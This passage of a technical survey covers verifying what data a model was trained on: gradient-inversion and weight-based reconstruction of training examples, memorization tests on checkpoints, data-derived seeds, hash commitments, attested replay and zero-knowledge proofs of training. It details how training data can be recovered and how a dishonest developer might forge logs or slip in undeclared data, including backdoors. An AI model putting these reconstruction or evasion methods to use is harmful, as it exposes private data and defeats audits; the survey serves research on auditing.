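Almost the same calculation can recover real data. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, began with a random image x′ and label y′ and adjusted both to minimize

‖∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y)‖²

where the second gradient comes from an unknown real example. As the gradients converged, so did the images. The method recovered digits, faces and colour photographs with only small errors. It also recovered sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model, with a few mismatched words. For the image tests, Zhu and colleagues used networks with random weights and modified them so that the gradients varied smoothly.

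*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that labels can be even easier to recover. For a single example, the last layer's bias gradient is the output minus the label, so its only negative entry belongs to the correct class.

The two lines of research reach different results mainly because they search for different amounts of data. Zhu and colleagues looked for one example that produced one gradient at known weights, a problem that usually has far more equations than unknowns. In distillation, a few images have to replace thousands, so the search can't return the original dataset even if it works perfectly.

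Larger batches make recovery slower. Zhu and colleagues explain that the examples in a batch can appear in any order without changing its gradient, which makes it harder for the search to converge on one answer. In *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, Chen and Campbell (2022) also attribute part of the leakage to the network's architecture.

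Lower precision offers limited protection. Storing gradients in 16 bits did not stop the recovery. Storing them as 8-bit integers did, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 53.7%. Rounding that leaves a single example recognizable can still hide that example's contribution to a large batch. In the bfloat16 replays by Suliman and colleagues, rounding sometimes hid a replaced example, which was one of 100 and so contributed only a hundredth of the update.

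### Recovering examples from final weights

In some cases the final weights are enough. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, studied classifiers with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Let Φ(w; x) be the network's output for the input x. If training continues long after the network has classified every example correctly, then for certain kinds of network the weights approach a direction that satisfies

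w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(w; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The weights are then a sum of gradients from the training examples, each multiplied by a coefficient λᵢ. Only examples on the margin, which the network classifies correctly but with the least confidence, have a λᵢ above zero. Haim and colleagues searched for inputs and values of λᵢ that satisfied this equation. From networks trained on 500 images, they recovered dozens of recognizable copies of the originals.

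For the colour images, this network has about 4.1 million weights and the 500 images have about 1.5 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns. Recovery became harder with more training images, and Haim and colleagues could not prove that the solution was unique. A log could make the task easier because it includes the starting weights. According to *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025), Loo and colleagues extended the method to use both the starting and the final weights.

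Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, put the threshold for reconstructing training data at p ≫ dn, where p is the number of weights, n the number of examples and d the number of values in each. They studied a network in which only the last layer is trained. With 100 colour images, dn is 307,200, and the reconstruction error fell only once p was of that order. When p was ten times dn, they recovered all 100 images. Besides the weights, however, their theorem requires knowing the space spanned by the network's internal representations of the training examples and the length of each example.

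*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves the seemingly opposite result that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the equation of Haim and colleagues. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the proof replaces an example x with two examples, x + αv and x − βv, which must activate the same units as x and belong to the same class. Among inputs that activate the same units, the gradient changes linearly with the input. If x had weight λ, the new examples can therefore make the same combined contribution with weights λβ/(α + β) and λα/(α + β), respectively. If the training data leave some direction of the input space unused, the new examples can lie arbitrarily far from the originals.

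Knowing the data's format can rule out many of these alternatives. Suppose one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. The split can brighten that pixel in one new image only by making it negative in the other, and no image file can contain a negative brightness. In experiments, Refael and colleagues found that the recovered images were much worse when all the pixel values were shifted by an amount unknown to the person attempting the recovery. An auditor who knows the format is in a much better position than that person.

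The optimizer also affects what the final weights reveal. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted the method to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, and to Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They asked how much information about the weights enters the target that the sum of gradients has to match:

- **Plain gradient descent (SGD).** The sum must point in the same direction as the entire list of weights, which fixes p − 1 numbers.
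- **Muon.** The sum must match the dominant pattern of each weight matrix. In the simplest case, this fixes m + n − 2 numbers for a matrix with m rows and n columns, or 1,998 for a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000.
- **Adam.** The target depends only on which weights have the largest absolute value and on their signs, so it fixes no continuous quantities.

For Adam, there are also provably at most as many equations as examples on the margin, under certain regularity conditions. With 100 such colour images, that gives at most 100 equations for about 307,000 unknowns, which is too few to identify the training set, even approximately.

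Habani and colleagues tested this on networks trained on 500 images. The table shows the average similarity between the 30 best reconstructions and the matching training images. A score of 1 means the images are identical, and scores above 0.4 count as recognizable.

| Training data | SGD | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Colour images, two classes | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
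| Colour images, ten classes | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Muon leads SGD partly because it needs fewer training steps. The theory describes the weights at the end of very long training, and Muon got close to that point in about 10,000 steps, while SGD took a million. With 100 images and longer training, SGD scored 0.62 and Muon 0.70, while Adam stayed at 0.15.

The result for Adam applies to the final weights and to methods based on this equation. It assumes an idealized version of the optimizer and does not cover language models. An auditor can still recover each batch's gradient from a log that includes the optimizer's running averages at every step. Adam may therefore make a finished model uninformative about its training data while the log remains informative.

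### When data can be recovered and when they can be replaced

A rough calculation shows how these findings might apply to a large language model. OPEN-1B trained on roughly 380 billion tokens and ended with a loss of about 2.6, or 3.75 bits per token. This is approximately the information needed to specify each token, given how predictable language is. Multiplying it by the number of tokens and dividing by the model's 1.6 billion weights gives the number of bits each weight would have to hold for the saved states to distinguish all plausible texts.

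| Spacing of saved states | Tokens in between | Bits needed per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of training only | 380 billion | 890 |
| Most of SwaFlow's log | 40 billion | 94 |
| OPEN-1B's log (every 100 steps) | 470 million | 1.1 |
| Every step | 4.7 million | 0.01 |

A weight stored in the usual format has 32 bits, or 96 if the log also includes AdamW's two running averages. If the log has only the start and end of training, there are far more plausible texts than possible final weights, so nearly all of those texts must lead to the same final weights as some other text. For a model of this size, the two numbers would be about equal if the logged states were 40 billion tokens apart. With a state every 100 steps, there are more than enough possible states that the plausible texts could each lead to a different one, even if a replay's tolerance makes most of the digits in each weight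 unusable.

Comparing the size of the training text with the capacity of the weights also explains why fine-tuning is different from pretraining. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models on 10,000 passages of at most 64 tokens, which take about 11 million bits to specify at 17 bits per token. The models' weights hold billions of bits, so they could contain enough information to identify the passages, even though other text nearly reproduced the models' behaviour. But having enough capacity doesn't prove that only one text fits the weights, and it doesn't provide a way to find that text.

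Prior knowledge of the data can change the count as much as closer checkpoints can. Suppose an auditor knows that every document in OPEN-1B's training data came from a pool of a billion documents, each about 1,000 tokens. Identifying one document then takes about 30 bits instead of 3,750, and identifying the whole sequence of documents takes about 7 bits per weight. In principle, even the final weights would have enough bits to distinguish the possible sequences. But as with Baluta's test, this holds only if the developer used nothing from outside the pool.

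## Experiments: testing a language model's checkpoints against its declared data

An auditor who already holds the declared text can check whether each checkpoint shows traces of the text that supposedly led to it, without having to recover anything from the weights. Choi and colleagues developed such a test for language models in the paper that introduced proof-of-training-data. It takes far less compute than replaying the training.

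### What the proof has to achieve

Proof-of-training-data is a protocol meant to show an auditor which data produced a set of weights. Choi and colleagues define it by two error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, which should both be far below ½. The auditor must accept a report of the true dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a report of any other dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, no matter how the developer made the false log, as long as the computation was feasible.

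A protocol needs two properties to achieve this:

- **Uniqueness.** The developer cannot find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints. Substitute batches threaten this property.
- **Faithfulness.** If the checkpoints could not have come from training on the declared data, the auditor can tell. Invented checkpoints and undeclared data threaten this property.

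The definition is stricter than that of proof-of-learning, which only has to defeat people who use less computation than the original training did. Choi and colleagues offer a set of heuristics and do not claim that these meet their definition.

### The memorization test

Language models predict a text slightly better if they have recently trained on it. To measure this, the auditor divides the log into segments, each containing the data between two neighbouring checkpoints, and uses some validation examples that the developer held out of training. For an example d and weights W, the memorization score is

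M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation examples) − (loss on d)

If Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i, the jump in the score across that segment is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the validation loss falls from 3.50 to 3.45 during a segment, while the loss on one of the segment's examples falls from 3.20 to 3.05. The example's score rises by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.40. Comparing with the validation loss removes the general improvement from training, and comparing with the previous checkpoint removes the effect of how easy or difficult the example is.

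For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on text from web pages. The run had 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, just under one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI had released these checkpoints with the exact order of the models' training data.

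On average, the examples in a segment had their highest score at the checkpoint immediately after it. The pattern also appeared when a GPT-2 model went through the same data twice, and it disappeared when the log contained a random order instead of the true one. Most individual examples showed the pattern, so the auditor can test a small sample; 1% of the data was usually enough, and sometimes 0.1% was.

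The auditor can turn this into a formal test of the declared order. For a given checkpoint, the auditor finds the median jump among examples from the whole run. If the declared segment were a random sample of the dataset, each of its examples would have an even chance of exceeding that median. The probability that at least 65 out of 100 would exceed it by chance is about 0.002, and for 650 out of 1,000 it is about 10⁻²¹. The auditor can pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so each one needs only a few examples.

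Choi and colleagues estimate that the added computation is 1.3% of that used for the original training. For each segment, the auditor computes four sets of losses, each on 1% as many examples as the segment contains. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a full training step on the same example, and 4 × 1% × ⅓ is about 1.3%. This figure excludes replays, and replaying one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add another 5.6%.

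### How long the traces last

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) later confirmed the effect with a proper control. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model from scratch, inserting whole batches of new text at known steps, and used the original model, which never saw those batches, as the control. The retrained model's loss on a batch dropped as soon as it had trained on that batch and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, probably because AdamW's running averages were still carrying the batch's gradient into later updates. The loss then drifted back to the original model's level.

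When checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, each one holds stronger traces of the last batches in its segment than of the earlier ones, which the model has partly forgotten. Choi and colleagues could still detect the traces in the largest Pythia model with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so the test is still useful when checkpoints are sparse, but it works better when they are frequent.

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured how well finished models retain their training data. They computed each model's loss on its own training batches, in the order of training, and produced 600 such curves for models of 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. Most curves dip, usually late in training, whereas a model that retained all its batches equally well would have a flat curve. Two of their findings affect audits.

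The dip becomes shallower as the number of training tokens per weight rises. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had about 70 tokens per weight, while OPEN-1B had about 240. This may also explain why the traces near the end of training were faint in the smallest Pythia model and clear in the largest. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had the most tokens per weight.

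A model also retains little of the text it trains on when the learning rate is close to zero. Bergsma and colleagues cite the largest Llama 3 model, whose developers used a set of mathematics problems in the last 40 million tokens of training. That was only about three steps, with the learning rate near zero, and by their analysis the model retained little of the data. The memorization test is therefore likely to be weak at the end of a run, where logs already tend to have gaps, but data that barely changed the weights may also matter less to the auditor.

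The auditor can at least predict where the traces should be strong. The shape of the curve depends mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Bergsma and colleagues predicted the curves from these settings, and the predicted and measured shapes had a correlation of about 0.98. An accurate log contains both settings, so an auditor could use it to check whether the traces fade as expected.

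### Estimating how much declared data the developer skipped

A developer may declare more data than the model trained on, for instance to exaggerate the amount of safety training. The jumps in the memorization score give an upper limit on the missing share. If the developer skipped an example, its jump should look like that of a validation example, because the model saw neither. The auditor picks a low threshold that a fraction p of the validation examples fall below, and finds the fraction F of the declared segment that also falls below it. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, then

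F = (1 − κ) · F_trained + κ · p ≥ κ · p

where F_trained is the fraction of the examples actually used that fall below the threshold. Dividing by p gives κ ≤ F/p. If the threshold is set so that 10% of validation examples fall below it and only 0.5% of the declared examples do, the developer skipped at most 5% of the segment.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 segments from which they had left out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data. With 1% of the data, the limit was close to zero for complete segments and consistently higher for the others, even those missing only 5%. It was also tight for complete segments in the two larger Pythia models, but not in the smallest.

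A high limit does not prove that anything is missing, because some examples the model trained on also have small jumps. The auditor can use it only to choose which segments to replay. A low limit is reassuring if the skipped examples would behave like validation examples, but they may not when the training data contain near-copies of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 passages that the original model could complete word for word, many of them software licences and other standard wording. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of them. A model's familiarity with a text therefore does not prove that the exact text was in its training data.

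### A random seed derived from the data

The memorization test does not establish uniqueness, since a second dataset might fit the same checkpoints. Choi and colleagues address this by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both must come from a random seed computed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. The developer can run several experiments on the same data by changing r. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the last examples in that order become the validation set. The auditor can recompute all of this from the data.

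Changing a single comma anywhere in the dataset produces an unrelated seed, which prevents a developer from designing data to fit known weights. To design an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the developer has to know the weights at the step where the model will train on it. But those weights depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the finished example. Any change to the example therefore changes the starting weights and reshuffles the data.

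The seed also helps detect the replacement of a single example, which replay sometimes missed in low-precision training. If a developer trains honestly and later swaps one example in the log, the altered dataset gives a different seed, and the existing checkpoints won't match the starting weights and data order that seed produces. But a developer who decides to lie before training can compute the seed from a false dataset and then train on different data, so the auditor still needs the other tests.

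The scheme rests on several assumptions:

- **The hash function behaves like a perfectly random one.** Cryptographers know that no real function fully does. Choi and colleagues leave the search for a more realistic assumption to later work.
- **Nobody can make examples that produce a chosen gradient at almost any weights.** Such examples would work even in an unpredictable order. Choi and colleagues know of no way to make them.
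- **Nobody can find a seed whose starting weights lead to a chosen final model.** Their argument for this is informal. A layer with b hidden units can have its units rearranged in b! ways without changing what the network computes, and for 100 units that is about 10¹⁵⁸ arrangements. Training from rearranged starting weights ends at correspondingly rearranged final weights. If these end points lie far apart, a random start is very unlikely to end near one particular set of weights. The argument fails for linear models, where training leads to almost the same weights from any start.
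- **The developer has the data before training on them.** Data that arrive in instalments are acceptable if each instalment gets its own seed and is large enough that nobody could search through its possible orders. Reinforcement learning falls outside the method because the model generates much of its training data as it goes along.
- **The log has at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.** The memorization test can only tell which segment an example belongs to. To check the order within a segment, the auditor needs a replay.

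*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar idea. The developer first commits to a dataset and then draws batches using a shared seed, so the auditor can recompute which examples belong in each batch.

A finished model can retain a trace of the order of its training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, correlated the probability that a model gives to each training example with the example's position in the training run. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about 10⁻⁸. The probabilities from an independently trained Pythia model showed almost no correlation with the order used to train its sister model, although the two models' data were largely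 the same.

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for a developer who suspects that somebody else's product is based on its model. It could also help an auditor connect a log to the model that people download, which may differ from the last checkpoint. The probabilities are exact as long as the original developer shuffled the data at random. In an audit, however, the developer who supplies the order may have a reason to lie, and could write down an order that suits the finished model. The seed removes most of that freedom, but with about 4 billion possible values of r, the luckiest could still give a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰ by chance alone. The auditor should therefore insist on much smaller probabilities.

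### Results for four kinds of false log

Choi and colleagues first built a log that switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. Such a join lets a developer hide all the data behind the first part of the second run. The weights moved unusually far at the join, which would lead an auditor to replay that segment. The join also showed in the memorization scores. In an honestly reported run, a checkpoint retains faint traces of many earlier segments, but in checkpoints after the join, those traces went back only as far as the join.

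A developer could try to disguise a large jump by inventing checkpoints that lie on a straight line between two real ones. In the experiment, the validation loss of these checkpoints looked normal. The memorization test still rejected them using 1% of the data, because they had not been trained on the declared segments and their scores did not peak where they should. The result was the same for the largest Pythia model.

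The method for estimating skipped data also helps detect when a developer has replaced declared data with undeclared data. The amount of training stays the same, so the distance between checkpoints may look normal, but the declared examples that were replaced should have unusually small jumps.

Undeclared data added to the declared data are much harder to find. Choi and colleagues added extra text to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more data as web text or 5% more as computer code. The memorization test showed no difference from an honest log. But the weights moved further than usual during that segment, and replaying it with only the declared data produced weights measurably different from the logged checkpoint. A replay also detected about 3% extra text in one segment of the smallest Pythia model's training.

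The auditor still has to find the right segment to replay. If the developer spread the extra data over most of the run, a few randomly chosen replays will probably include an altered segment. If the developer put enough extra data in one segment, the auditor can identify that segment by its unusual distance. A modest amount in one segment may not produce an unusual distance, and replaying one of the 18 segments at random would find it only about 6% of the time.

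### Declared and undeclared data

In the memorization test, the auditor computes the model's loss on a particular text. The developer supplies the declared data, but the auditor has no undeclared text to test. Even a perfect result on every declared example therefore does not rule out that the model also trained on other data.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) found the same asymmetry in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, which proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI companies. To check that a company had used the trust's data, they suggested planting secret input-response pairs in the dataset and testing whether the finished model had learned them. They acknowledged that a company could pass this test and still add data of its own. To show that it had not, they suggested replaying parts of the training log. They also suggested comparing the model's performance with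 what the licensed amount of data should allow, although this could reveal only a large addition.

Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions of data, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. A novel of 120,000 tokens would make up about 0.02% of one GPT-2 segment, less than a hundredth of the smallest share they added in any test. They say the method also cannot detect small direct changes to the weights, and warn that a developer might mask large changes by misreporting settings such as the learning rate.

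Later comparisons support this assessment. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) adapted the memorization test to the fine-tuning of a language model with 4 billion weights and found that 86% of small, targeted manipulations succeeded despite it, the same share as with no check. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the test cannot reliably detect added data. The test works better as a way to screen every segment with little compute and decide which ones to replay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists both methods for this sort of audit.

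The auditor is in a better position if they suspect a particular source and have a copy of it. They could measure the jumps for a large collection of disputed documents at every checkpoint and compare them with the jumps for similar documents that the model cannot have seen. If the disputed documents had clearly larger jumps after one segment, that would be strong evidence that the developer had used the collection in that segment. If their jumps were no larger after any segment, that would support a claim that the collection was excluded, provided that the checkpoints are genuine and close enough together for the traces not to have faded. The result for a single document would usually be inconclusive, because the jumps of trained and untrained examples overlap considerably and the test gets most of its power from averaging over many examples.

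## Cryptography: records sealed while the model is being trained

All the checks so far use a log that the developer could have written or rewritten after training ended. By then the developer knows every checkpoint, knows which data have caused a dispute, and has as much time as it needs to search for a substitute batch. Cryptography can remove these advantages by making the developer commit to each part of the log during training.

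### Commitments and hash chains

A hash function turns any file into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. To commit to a batch, a developer hashes it together with a random number and publishes the hash. As Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, the random number keeps outsiders from learning the contents, and the developer can't present a different batch later because one with a matching hash is too hard to find.

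A developer can reduce a whole dataset to a single hash by hashing each document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Anyone who has the root can confirm that a given document belongs to the dataset using one other hash per level of the tree, or about 30 hashes for a billion documents.

A hash chain puts records in a fixed order. If H is the hash function and ∘ joins strings, the value after step i is

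cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ∘ recordᵢ)

Changing the record of step 500 changes c₅₀₀ and every value after it. This protects the log only if someone else receives the values as training proceeds, because a developer who keeps the chain private can easily recompute the later values.

Suppose the developer of the one-weight model trains on (2, 3), which moves the weight from 1 to 1.2, and the owner of that example later objects. If the developer has shown nobody the log, it can now list (1, 3) instead, which gives the same update. A commitment to (2, 3) published before the objection would prevent this substitution. With such a commitment, the auditor can remove from the identified set every history in which the developer kept honest records and altered them afterwards.

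A developer who planned to lie from the start could still train on (2, 3) and commit to (1, 3). A published commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date, but the training behind it may be older. If the run uses no unpredictable input from outside, the developer could train in secret, prepare a false log, and only then start publishing commitments on schedule.

One remedy is to choose the batches with public randomness after the developer has committed to the dataset. *zkUnlearner* calculates the effect for a dataset of 1,024 examples, split into batches of ten, where the developer wants to hide one example. A developer who can choose freely has about 3.3 × 10²³ possible substitute batches. With the remedy, public randomness sets all 103 batches in each pass through the data.

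The auditor's choices must also come after the commitment. In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues have the scientist publish a Merkle root after each pass through the data. Randomness that appears only later, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger, then determines which segments the verifier replays. The scientist can delete the other checkpoints, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the researchers' tests. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a scientist who knows there will be ten replays in total can safely fabricate the rest of the run once the tenth segment has been announced. They also leave the ledger to a full implementation, along with a check that the committed segments join into one run ending at the submitted model.

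### How Training Witnesses records an update

Training Witnesses, the system by Liu and Sharma, seals a record of every update. Software called the prover runs beside the training program on the same machine, and a verifier checks the finished record. The trainer may be dishonest and may control nearly everything on the machine, including most of the prover. The verifier trusts only a small attestation program inside the prover, and holds a copy of the starting weights and optimizer state.

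The record opens with a hash of that starting state and a hash of the compiled program that computes an update. The system also measures the program's size, because a program with a dataset hidden inside it could train on data that never appear in a batch. The following then happens at each update:

1. The prover records short summaries of the weights and of the optimizer's state, along with hashes of the batch.
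2. The trainer computes the update, and the prover records summaries of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. The attestation program derives a random number from these entries, the previous record and a secret. The number decides whether the prover replays the step.
4. In a replay, the prover repeats the update from the recorded state, batch and program. It compares the full optimizer state, the summary of the weights and one randomly chosen weight.
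5. The prover signs the record, links it to the previous one and replaces the signing key.

So the trainer must hand over the result of a step before learning whether the prover will replay it. The verifier checks the signatures, the recorded results of the replays, and whether each update starts from the state where the previous one ended. It doesn't repeat any training, so unlike the auditor in an ordinary replay check, it doesn't need hardware that can run the model.

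The summary of the weights has to be quick to compute, and the verifier must be able to match it to a published checkpoint. Liu and Sharma use a sketch. They multiply a weight matrix θ, whose rows have d entries, by a fixed random matrix Q with d rows and only l columns, which shrinks each row of θ from d numbers to l. A change δ to a row leaves the sketch unchanged only if δQ = 0. Any l rows of a random Q are almost certainly linearly independent, so such a change must alter at least l + 1 entries. With d = 1,000 and l = 100, for example, any change to 100 or fewer weights in a row alters the sketch. A change to more weights can go undetected by the sketch, but it is more likely to include the weight chosen at random in a replay.

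### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and Sharma prove two properties. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts with probability 1 if the declared program turns each recorded state and batch into the next recorded state and the final model is in the record. *Soundness* means that if at least k updates are invalid, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε^k, where ε is the greatest chance that a single invalid update goes undetected. It also means that the chance of accepting a final model that is missing from the record is negligible.

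The size of ε depends on what the developer altered. Let p be the share of steps that the prover replays. If an invalid update changes the optimizer's state, a replay always exposes it, so it escapes with probability 1 − p. This should cover most false batches in a run with AdamW, because a different batch normally changes the running averages. If the developer altered only the weights, and in a way that the sketch misses, the bound is much weaker:

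chance of escape ≤ 1 − p · G/n

Here n is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number of weights that such a change must alter. For a change within one row, with l = 100, p = 0.01 and 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is a worst case, but in experiments Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a model with 100 million weights without changing its sketch, and the sketch exposed every attempt they report.

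An update counts as valid whenever the declared batch produces exactly the recorded weights and optimizer state. A different batch that produces exactly the same result would therefore also pass, as it would in any replay check.

### How many altered steps a replay catches

Suppose the prover replays each step independently with probability p, and a replay exposes any altered step. The chance of detecting at least one of k altered steps is

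1 − (1 − p)^k

The table gives the result when the prover replays 1% of steps.

| Altered steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 459 | 99% |

For a given replay rate, the chance of detection depends on how many steps the undeclared data touch, not on the length of the run. Replaying 1% of steps gives a 99% chance of detection if the data touch 459 steps, which is about 0.6% of the total in OPEN-1B. Replaying 5% lowers the number needed to 90. Suppose a developer slipped in 1,152 undeclared stretches of text, as many as one OPEN-1B batch holds. At the 1% rate, the chance of detection would be more than 99.99% if each stretch were in a different step, but 1% if they were all in one batch. Small alterations are also hard to catch in SciCheck, where the chance of replaying one particular segment was between 1.5% and 12% for the runs that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

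The calculation also assumes the developer has only one attempt. A developer who altered 459 steps and could restart at will would get a clean record after about 100 runs on average. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register each run in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure. Large honest runs also break down, as OPEN-1B's did several times, so auditors would need a rule for resuming them that dishonest developers couldn't exploit.

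In experiments, Liu and Sharma replaced, added and removed training sequences at points spread evenly through a run, with 1% of steps replayed. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain for the amounts of data that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The memorization test of Choi and colleagues did worse, but an auditor can also use it on an old log, while a developer has to install Training Witnesses before training begins.

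Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On two processors, with 1% of steps replayed, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In these runs, the processors spent part of their time waiting for one another, so some of the extra copying happened during those waits. Nobody has yet published such measurements for a cluster of thousands of processors.

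The measured speed and the proved guarantee apply to different versions of the system. The proofs assume a cryptographically secure link to the attestation program, such as a virtual machine that proves it ran a given program correctly. The fast version instead scrambles the attestation program to stop the person running it from extracting its keys or changing its behaviour. Liu and Sharma describe this as an engineering assumption. They gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record and it failed, but they did not conduct a full professional security audit. This is weak evidence that the program would withstand a large company or a government that controls the machine and has months to study it.

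### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), a developer can use one to prove that it correctly trained a model on a committed dataset while revealing nothing else about the model or the dataset. The verifier then doesn't have to trust a program on the developer's machine.

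Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random vector r and check whether A(Br) = Cr. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and r is (1, 2), then Br = (2, 7) and A(Br) = (16, 34). The correct C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), so Cr is also (16, 34). If the developer had changed the 12 to 13, Cr would be (16, 36) and the check would fail. For large n × n matrices, this check takes about n² operations instead of n³. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to committed numbers that the verifier never sees.

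Neural networks also contain operations that are not sums or products, such as ReLU. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles ReLU by having the developer commit to the binary digits of each input z, including a sign bit b that is 1 for negative numbers. The proof establishes that b is 0 or 1 (by showing that b(b − 1) = 0), that the digits add up to z, and that the output is (1 − b)z. In a test on a network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 images, proving the operations one after another took 49 seconds per update. Combining the proofs for 16 or more updates reduced this to under a second per update.

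If any operation in any update is wrong, the verifier accepts the proof with only negligible probability. It would therefore almost certainly catch a single altered step, which replaying 1% of the steps would miss 99 times in 100. As with Training Witnesses, though, an exact substitute batch would pass.

The main obstacle is scale. The table compares what different systems prove and how far researchers have developed them. The entry for VeriLoRA, a system for fine-tuning language models, relies on the description in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). That paper's own proposal is in the last row.

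| System | What the proof covers | Largest case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Every operation in an update on committed data | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update |
| *zkUnlearner* | Retraining without the removed data | One update of a network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs | 0.94 seconds per update |
| VeriLoRA | An update of a small add-on to a fixed language model | 13 billion weights, most of them fixed | About 250 seconds per update |
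| Peigné and colleagues | Random samples of the computation in a full training run | Not built; estimates for 405 billion weights | 2–10% added to the cost of training |

*zkUnlearner* commits to a table of bits and combines each example with its bit, so that a zero removes the example from the calculation. The developer can then prove a retraining run without revealing which examples it removed or how many.

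*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that fine-tuning is the natural place to start with language models, because the developer trains only a small add-on and leaves the large model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* states that its proof fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. Other proofs don't check the individual training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes one that certifies only that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated loss on inputs chosen by the auditor. The computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of training, but it can't prove a claim about the dataset, because many training histories can lead to the same loss.

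Most of these systems use whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, because floating-point rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is correct. The proof therefore covers an approximation of the run instead of the arithmetic the processors carried out. Privacy is also incomplete. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, because the public verification program contains it. Many developers treat that procedure as a trade secret.

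### A design for frontier models

Peigné and colleagues try to overcome these limits by proving only random samples of the real floating-point computation. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the training procedure, the starting weights and the dataset, without revealing the procedure. The auditor then picks random examples, and the developer proves that it carried out one update on them, which ties the hash to an actual computation.

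During training, the developer's machines hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. An auditor's device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between machines. Once the developer can no longer change part of this record, the auditor selects a step from that part, one of the step's results, and 4,605 random entries in that result. The developer must then prove that each entry follows from the committed inputs.

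The number 4,605 comes from the detection formula. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the auditor's chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% are wrong, the auditor has a 37% chance of catching any of them.

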